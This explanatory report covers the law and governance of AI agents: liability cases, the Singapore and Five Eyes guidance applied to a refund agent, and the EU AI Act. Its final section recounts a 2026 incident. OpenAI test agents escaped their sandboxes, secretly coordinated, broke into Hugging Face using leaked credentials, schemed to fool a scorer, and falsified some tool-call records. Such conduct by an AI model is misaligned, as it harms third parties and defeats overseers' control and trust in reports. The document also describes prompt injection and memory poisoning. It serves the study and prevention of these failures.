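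Air Canada tried something close to the legal-person argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the same site said the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

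British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held in February 2024 that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the dispute. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that gave bad information, and an agent that takes actions for a customer may raise harder questions about who authorised what.

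California has since put a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. The law doesn't specify how the developer, deployer and user should divide liability.

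### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. An identifier can help the claimant find the right defendant, but proving carelessness usually requires further evidence, such as the agent's logs and the permissions the deployer gave it.

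US courts sometimes assess carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost, *B*, was less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B < P × L*

This is close to the earlier rule for when an agent should ask for approval, which counts only the losses that a review would prevent. In the purchasing example, with reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a review was worth its cost only if a mistake would cost more than about $7,350. A deployer who left out the review would look careless if a mistake would cost more than that, and reasonable otherwise.

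The worse people are at reviewing an agent's requests, the easier it is for a deployer to defend not asking them for approval. A claimant would do better to argue that the deployer should have taken a precaution that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, such as giving the agent a narrower credential.

Product liability can make the maker of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness. In practice, it often differs less from negligence than this suggests. In many US states, someone who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is also much of what a negligence claimant would argue. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in the United States. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*,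 but the parties later settled.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It would not compensate the user who bought the plane ticket and lost only money, or a business like PocketOS for its lost records. US courts are also generally reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, although there are exceptions for careless false statements like the one in Moffatt's case.

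Contracts will therefore determine who is liable for many ordinary agent mistakes. Most US states have adopted a model law under which automated systems can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The user in the cheesecake example would probably owe the airline for the ticket and have to seek the money from the deployer, whose terms of service may well exclude or cap such claims. A user who wants protection from this kind of loss needs to have it included in the agreement before the agent starts spending.

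### Whether published practices set the legal standard

No court or statute appears to have adopted the white paper's seven practices, or any other published list for AI agents, as the standard of care in negligence cases. A court could still consider such a list as evidence of what a careful company does. But following common practice does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, the court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry working radios, even though few tugboats had them. A court could likewise find an entire industry careless for giving its agents overly broad credentials.

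Legislators can give published practices more weight. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts consider compliance when an agent's user faces liability, and point to a 2023 US proposal to shield companies that follow cybersecurity best practices. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given businesses that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, a defence against some negligence claims over data breaches.

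Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through means such as testing or feedback from others. An internal review counts only if the company substantially follows NIST's risk management framework for AI or a similar one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence does not determine how courts decide private negligence claims.

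A defence for agent deployers would need more precise rules than the white paper provides. A court can check whether a company required approval for payments above $1,000, but it would struggle to apply a rule that "either the system deployer or the user" should test the agent. NIST's planned practice guide may be specific enough. If lawmakers tie a defence to it, they will have to keep it current, or companies could escape liability by following precautions that newer agents can get around.

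## Guidance and law for organisations that deploy agents

Two official documents from 2026 give companies much more detailed advice than the 2023 white paper. Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from its digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA, which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The other document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in four other countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), which announced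 it on 1 May.

The two documents recommend many of the same precautions but disagree about how much to trust agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad access. IMDA has no such rule and wants companies to weigh the risks, reduce them and decide whether they can accept what remains. One of its model cases is an agent that calculates and pays salaries at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Payroll is sensitive and not low-risk, so the five governments' agencies would presumably have advised against using an agent for it.

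The agencies' rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of their guidance, which is partly for operators of critical infrastructure and explains how to control high-stakes actions. The rule makes more sense as a starting point, since the agencies tell organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand gradually. They also say that, until security practices mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

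### Choosing the job

A refund agent is a useful test of both documents because it handles money, but usually in small amounts. Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen equipment gets 300 refund requests a day. It wants an agent to read each customer's message, look up the order and the delivery record, apply the refund policy and send the money.

IMDA's framework has four dimensions: limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Under the first, a company estimates how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. The harm depends on what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. A mistake is more likely if the task is complex, if the agent chooses its own steps, or if it reads material from outsiders. Risk also rises if several agents interact,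 or if a vendor reveals little about how its agent works.

Each refund is small, which counts in favour of using the agent. But the shop may never recover money it pays out by mistake, and every message comes from a stranger who gains if the agent approves the refund.

IMDA also notes that ordinary software with fixed rules suits some jobs better than an agent. If the shop refunds any unused item that comes back within 30 days, the software can trigger the payment when the warehouse scans the parcel. Only the arguable cases, such as a pan that arrived dented or never arrived, need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and suggests considering whether to eliminate a low-value process.

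The shop could copy how Dayos, a business automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos says the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate.

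A similar scheme for refunds might look like this:

| Request | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100, and the records support it | Pays the refund | Audit a sample every two weeks |
| $100 to $1,000, or the records conflict | Recommends a decision | Approve or refuse |
| Over $1,000, or possible fraud | Passes on the file | Decide without a recommendation |

The $100 limit follows from the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a review costs $1, and reviewers catch half the errors, a review pays for itself when the refund is above $100. If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be about $370.

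### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the security risks into five groups, and the refund agent could run into all of them.

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access. If the refund agent can edit any account, a customer who tricks it can edit other people's accounts too. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who has none.
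- **Design and configuration risks** come from setting the system up badly, for example by checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour risks** come from what the agent does with its goal. An agent told to minimise complaints might simply refund everyone.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent a delivery date, and the next may treat it as a fact and pay.
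- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents each handle part of a decision and nobody can tell from the logs which of them caused the mistake.

Conflicts between agents are an example of a structural risk. IMDA imagines a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain size. Both agents do their jobs, but the company ends up breaking a promise to the customer. Air Canada's experience with its chatbot suggests that the company may have to honour that promise.

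These groups overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to diagnose what went wrong. They also leave out most of what Shavit and colleagues call abuse, such as a criminal running an agent to scam people, because the agencies are helping organisations protect themselves from outsiders and dishonest employees.

### Permissions and spending limits

IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to limits that the agent only reads in its instructions. The shop could build its refund tool to accept only an order number and an amount. The payment system would block any refund that exceeds what the customer spent, repeats an earlier refund for the same item, or goes anywhere except the original card. These limits would work even if the model didn't recognise a trick, so a customer who talked the agent into an undeserved refund would get back at most what they paid for their own order.

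The agent also needs to read orders, but it doesn't need to change prices or search every customer's history. According to IMDA, the agent's powers shouldn't exceed those of the person it acts for, so a clerk who can refund only $50 shouldn't be able to start an agent that can refund $100.

A company can check such boundaries by trying to cross them. The consultancy Knovel Engineering did this for a Singapore property developer whose internal agent answered questions about the business. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about data that each account wasn't supposed to see. It then compared the answers with those authorised accounts received.

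A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If the average request is for $30, the shop pays at most about $9,000 on an ordinary day, so it might set a daily limit of $12,000. Fraudsters who discovered a message that reliably fooled the agent could get no more than 120 refunds of $100 before payments stopped. Without the daily limit, the losses would continue until somebody noticed. But honest customers would also have to wait once the fraudsters had used up the limit.

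Terminal 3's payroll agent has a stricter version of these controls. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the most it may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also does the calculations that involve salaries and bank details, so the agent sees only reference codes and can't leak the actual data. The margin is a weak point, because if it is wide enough for genuine expenses, it also leaves room for some false ones.

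Limits can also go out of date while an agent is working. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company has a support agent that can look up customer accounts, and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing what it can access. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions from when it started, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company hasn't separated them properly. A careful refund policy would be little help here, so the shop would also need to check permissions at each request and keep the refund agent apart from the others.

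Even a check at each request can miss a change that happens before the action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. Shajari's system gives each authorisation a version number and rejects the order if that number is out of date just before the order goes through. If the shop cut its refund limit from $100 to $20 after a wave of fraud, it could use the same method to stop larger refunds that were still waiting. Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated broker.

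### Approvals that people can judge

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's job. It lists payments among the irreversible actions, which read literally would require a person to approve every refund, but elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Only the threshold makes sense for small refunds, because the agent would save little work if a person had to approve each one.

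The Australian Signals Directorate wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default if no approver is available. For example, a customer who makes a $400 claim at midnight, when no approver is working, would have to wait until morning.

An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. It can also ask again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. For a disputed refund, the clerk should see the amount, the customer's story and the evidence against it, such as a courier's record of a signature. An order number alone would be about as uninformative as the identifier in the PocketOS deletion.

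IMDA suggests detecting approval fatigue by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. The override rate is as hard to interpret here as it is for coding agents. Response times are more useful because nobody can assess a disputed delivery in two seconds. The shop would learn most by occasionally slipping in a refund it knows is wrong, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

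The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests requiring several agents to approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and adding human approval when they are high. This requires less human review than checking every action, but agents that use the same model may make the same mistakes.

### Logs and shutdown

The refund agent's log should contain the customer's message, the records the agent read, the payment request and the name of any approver. It should also identify the version of the model and its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently when given an identical prompt, so the shop can't rely on rerunning the case to see what happened.

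Logs of every step are huge and repetitive, so IMDA advises companies to prioritise logging risky activities, such as financial transactions, and to prevent anyone from deleting the records of a failure. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. It also recommends checking an agent's reports against independent records. Every night, the shop could compare the refunds in the agent's log with the payment company's statement. A discrepancy would reveal a problem even if the agent's own report showed none.

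Companies should decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alarm. IMDA advises that a minor alarm can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until somebody has investigated. For the refund agent, a serious alarm might be an attempt to open another customer's account or a sudden rush of $99 claims. When the shop stops the agent's program, it should also revoke the agent's payment credential and hold any queued payments, because those already approved could still go through.

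Clerks would then have to take over. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take on entry-level work, until nobody knows how to do the job when the agent fails. The white paper's advice to prepare a fallback does little to address this. The shop could keep its clerks in practice by giving them some ordinary requests every week, though this would reduce the savings.

### Hijacking, credentials and outside components

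Security against hijackers is the biggest addition to the white paper's seven practices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend screening what an agent reads for planted instructions, checking what its tools return, and teaching it to judge how much to trust each source. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data could move through the whole system. For the refund agent, the trace starts with the customer's message, which could contain an instruction to approve the claim.

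Some companies keep unvetted text from outsiders away from their agents. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has employees check outsiders' messages before its public demonstration agent receives them. This works for a demonstration, but a shop that paid clerks to read every refund request before the agent did would gain little from the agent. Filters will miss some attacks, so limits in the payment system matter more for a refund agent than for one that reads only internal documents.

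If an agent has long-term memory, a malicious document it finds during a routine search can corrupt that memory and change the agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026). Chu reviewed 116 papers and sorted them into 28 categories by the part of the agent involved and how quickly the attack takes effect. Seven categories had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. These counts are rough, because Chu classified the papers alone and companies may use defences they haven't published. The refund agent can avoid most of this risk by keeping no memory from one customer to the next and looking up past claims in the shop's own database.

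Credentials also get much more attention than they did in 2023. Shavit and colleagues mainly wanted identifiers so that people could trace an agent after it caused harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also use identity to limit what an agent can do before it causes harm. Like NIST, they want each agent to have its own identity and only temporary access. They also recommend a register of trusted agents, so that systems can reject unlisted ones. IMDA adds that records should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. It acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble with agents that serve several people with different permissions, or that create other agents.

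Outside components are the third major addition. The refund agent might use another company's tool to estimate the chance of fraud, and that tool can return instructions to the model along with a score. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones. Agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The guidance recommends neutral descriptions, an inventory of components, and a list of approved tools and their versions. The shop would then have to approve an update to the fraud tool before the agent could use it.

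Two organisations in IMDA's case studies go further. The pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines the agents built into each supplier's software to that supplier's system. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its programmers coding agents but at first banned connections to outside tool servers. Both rules make the agents somewhat less convenient to use, but the organisation does not have to test every combination of products.

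The five governments' guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations and does little to rank them, which is a problem for a small shop. It also acknowledges that gaps in current testing methods make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. A company could therefore follow every recommendation and still not know how safe its agent is. This is a good reason to start with controls that limit losses whatever the agent does, such as the daily limit and the restriction to the original card.

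### Naming the people responsible

IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among four groups. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and what data they may see. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set minimum protections and try to break in. Employees who use agents must follow the rules, attend training and report problems. In the shop, the head of customer service might set the refund limits and be responsible for them, while the product team would be responsible for a payment tool that failed to enforce them.

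IMDA's scheme is clearer than the white paper, which left open whether the deployer or the user should test the agent. Under the scheme, the shop's product team, rather than a customer whose refund goes wrong, has to test the agent.

The scheme is less specific about outside suppliers. IMDA tells companies to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts. If a supplier can't provide proper logs or narrow credentials, the company should consider another product or give the agent a smaller job. A small business has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, so it may only be able to give the agent a smaller job.

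IMDA advises companies to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, explain what it is allowed to decide, and give them a human contact. The human contact also lets customers challenge a refund agent that wrongly refuses their claim, an error that a spending limit would not catch.

### Expanding in stages

Both documents recommend giving agents more freedom gradually. GovTech began in October 2025 with two coding agents, limited to its own employees and less sensitive systems. During that phase, it built central logging and a safer way to connect to outside tools. It is now extending access to programmers elsewhere in government and plans to include contractors later. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that organisations should be ready to take freedom away after failures.

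The shop could first have the agent recommend decisions while clerks still make them. A month of this would produce about 9,000 comparisons. If the clerks found the agent wrong in 180 cases, its error rate would be the 2% assumed in setting the $100 limit. If the rate was different, the shop could adjust that limit. It could then let the agent pay refunds with a starting limit of $20, and raise it later.

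A trial like this measures ordinary mistakes well but gives little evidence about hijacking. Fraudsters have no reason to attack an agent that can't pay them, so they may arrive only after the shop has concluded that the agent is safe. The company would have to hire people to attack the agent before each increase in the limit, and keep the daily limit even after a long run without trouble.

### What the EU AI Act requires

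The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules depend mainly on what a system is for, and much less on how freely it acts. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work within the listed uses, unless they profile people.

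Refunds aren't on the list, so the shop's agent would probably not be high-risk even if it paid out thousands of dollars a day unsupervised. It probably would be high-risk if the shop also let it assess which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The Act separately requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. Oversight should match the risk and the system's autonomy, so Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of every action. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with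 the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These duties resemble IMDA's voluntary advice, but they don't suit some agents well. A recruiter can ignore an agent's bad recommendation about a candidate, but can't undo a rejection email the agent has already sent. Agents that act directly may therefore need an approval step before they act, so that people can override them in time.

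The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, a company that uses an agent to screen job applicants can use Article 14 as a guide to its future obligations, though data protection and discrimination law already apply.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the Act leaves gaps in how it covers agents. Its definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy, so it clearly covers agents in principle. The case is harder when a provider sells a general-purpose assistant and a customer then uses it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But that customer may know very little about how the system works, and the original provider can avoid the duty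 to help by clearly ruling out high-risk uses.

An agent might also take on a sensitive use without anyone deciding that it should. An office assistant told to "deal with" a full inbox could start ranking job applications it finds there. The Act's reliance on intended purpose works badly in this case because nobody intended the assistant to rank applicants. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models reduce the problem, but they concern large-scale risks from the model and don't cover how an employer should supervise the assistant.

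### What developers disclose

IMDA advises companies to ask suppliers how their agents work, but many suppliers publish little about safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30, and no information about external testing for 23.

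The index counts what developers disclose, so developers may have tested some of those agents carefully without publishing the results. Unpublished results are little help to the shop choosing a refund agent. If it can't get them under a confidentiality agreement, it has to do its own testing or limit the agent to a job where it could tolerate the worst outcome.

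## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Testing an agent can itself cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the incident from the first signs of trouble that spring to the planned repairs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents reasoned and worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

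The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI limited them to seven questions about a period ending on 13 July and could redact non-public information from their report. The safeguards and repairs were outside their scope, so claims about which safeguards would have worked come almost entirely from OpenAI.

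### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

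OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in parallel, starting on 7 July. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

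The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. But they all installed software through the same internal package service, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a note asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

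The agents used the board to organise. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. The agents developed rules for claiming work and vetoing risky plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so much of their later work went into finding a way to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

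### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful material about the test. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked onto the public internet and still worked. The next day, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

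About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely. If the figures are right, hiding the answer key better would have removed only part of the agents' reason to attack.

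The agents generally understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One acknowledged this and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering.

No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. This suggests that a reporting channel might have helped, although the agents who saw no channel didn't look for one.

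### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action that ended this |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test can continue |
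| 5 July | The package service has crashed, and staff find that an intruder has taken administrator control | OpenAI rebuilds the service, fixes the flaw it found and restarts cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
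| 19 July | A security tool detects agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |

The most damaging mistake was probably restarting the test on 7 July. Staff had repaired one flaw, but OpenAI's incident response leaders hadn't understood why the message board mattered. The restarted test gave similar agents the same impossible tasks and the same shared service, and agents reached the internet again within about a day.

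OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face, since it was unaware of the attack while it was happening (Fortune, 2026). At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the limits on the agents failed

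The first of the white paper's seven practices, testing whether an agent suits its task, is awkward to apply when the task is itself a test. But OpenAI could have checked the test as well as the agent. OpenAI describes the unsolved tasks as a significant factor in what happened, so removing the impossible ones would probably have helped. It is hard, though, to tell impossible tasks from possible ones that no model has solved yet, and the latter are useful for measuring stronger models.

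OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its assignment, but only after the incident. Running one beforehand might have shown that this model needed stronger containment.

The second practice, limiting the agent's actions and requiring approval, was partly in place. When one agent tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, which could connect on its behalf. Until early July, the agents shared a credential for that service, contrary to least privilege. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs after the crash, but the agents found another way to use the service, so a narrower credential wouldn't have been enough on its own.

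Nobody had to approve the agents' actions, and people could hardly have approved them all with tens of thousands of agents running. Automatic review was more realistic. OpenAI later ran Codex's Auto-review on a set of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

The white paper also suggests time-outs. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they could reason for longer, and some ran for days. A pause for review after a few hours might have caught the problem early, though neither account includes a test of this. The pause would also have interfered with measuring how much the models could achieve with a large budget.

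The third practice, default behaviour, failed most clearly. The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, and they knowingly disobeyed. OpenAI reports that the tendency to attack outside systems can drop to less than 1% of its original level when the model runs with Codex's normal scaffold and instructions. That is a large effect for a simple precaution, but the experiments are preliminary and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the results.

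Training had also taught the research model unsafe behavior. In one training task, an agent had to set the update time of a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. The white paper makes developers mainly responsible for cautious defaults, but OpenAI's training had rewarded incautious behavior.

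### Why nobody caught the agents sooner

The fourth practice is legibility. The agents' reasoning was unusually legible, and they wrote openly in it about cheating, but nobody was reading it at the time.

The record of the agents' actions was less reliable, because agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. Every example the investigators found was a small test, apparently meant to help fool the scorer rather than people. Still, a ledger built from those records would have contained some errors.

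The transcripts were also too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to review them. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description.

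Automatic monitoring, the fifth practice, covered only part of the activity. OpenAI's security tools monitored its network and raised real alarms. The company's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on internal coding and didn't cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That is plausible, given how explicit the agents were, but OpenAI might still not have stopped them. On 27 June, staff received a genuine alarm, traced it correctly and let the test continue. A similar monitor may also catch less with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is less revealing.

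Attributability, the sixth practice, failed for Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence of what the agents did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it reconstructed more than 17,000 events. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI by comparing their findings. Both had found the same stolen credentials, and the address of OpenAI's package service had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

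An agent identifier like the one Chan and colleagues propose would probably have helped little here, because the agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to present their own. A record at the edge of OpenAI's network linking each outgoing connection to a test run would have been more useful. This is also an inference, but OpenAI does say that its network controls were partly meant to prevent agents from acting untraceably.

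OpenAI was able to turn its agents off, as the seventh practice requires, but slowly. The alarm came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their containers. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job using the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version. A complete list of running models would presumably have made this quicker.

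### Other incidents in 2026

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cyber evaluations it had misconfigured. The incidents went back to April. In AISI's tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions over 122 runs.

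Victims can also wait a long time to hear about an incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. In another case, an agent gained access to a Medicare portal in June, and Australia learned of it 84 days later.

### Bad configuration or bad behaviour

Some of these failures come from how people set up a test, and others from an agent exceeding limits it understands. If a developer accidentally connects a practice network to the internet, an agent may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise. In that case, the main fault is the configuration. An agent that recognises a company as off limits and attacks it anyway has departed from its task, even if a setup mistake made the attack possible.

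The Hugging Face break-in involved both companies' mistakes and the agents' own choices. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, ran a vulnerable shared service and left gaps in its monitoring. The agents also used a computing environment that another company, a customer of the cloud provider Modal, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), said that Modal's own platform was not compromised. None of these mistakes required the agents to break into Hugging Face, and the agents often wrote that doing so was outside their task.

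OpenAI and METR differ on which kind of failure deserves more attention. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also stresses that its customers' agents have safeguards that the agents in this incident lacked. METR puts more weight on the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

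Hugging Face has been fairly forgiving. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither statement settles the disagreement, because an agent can cause damage without meaning to.

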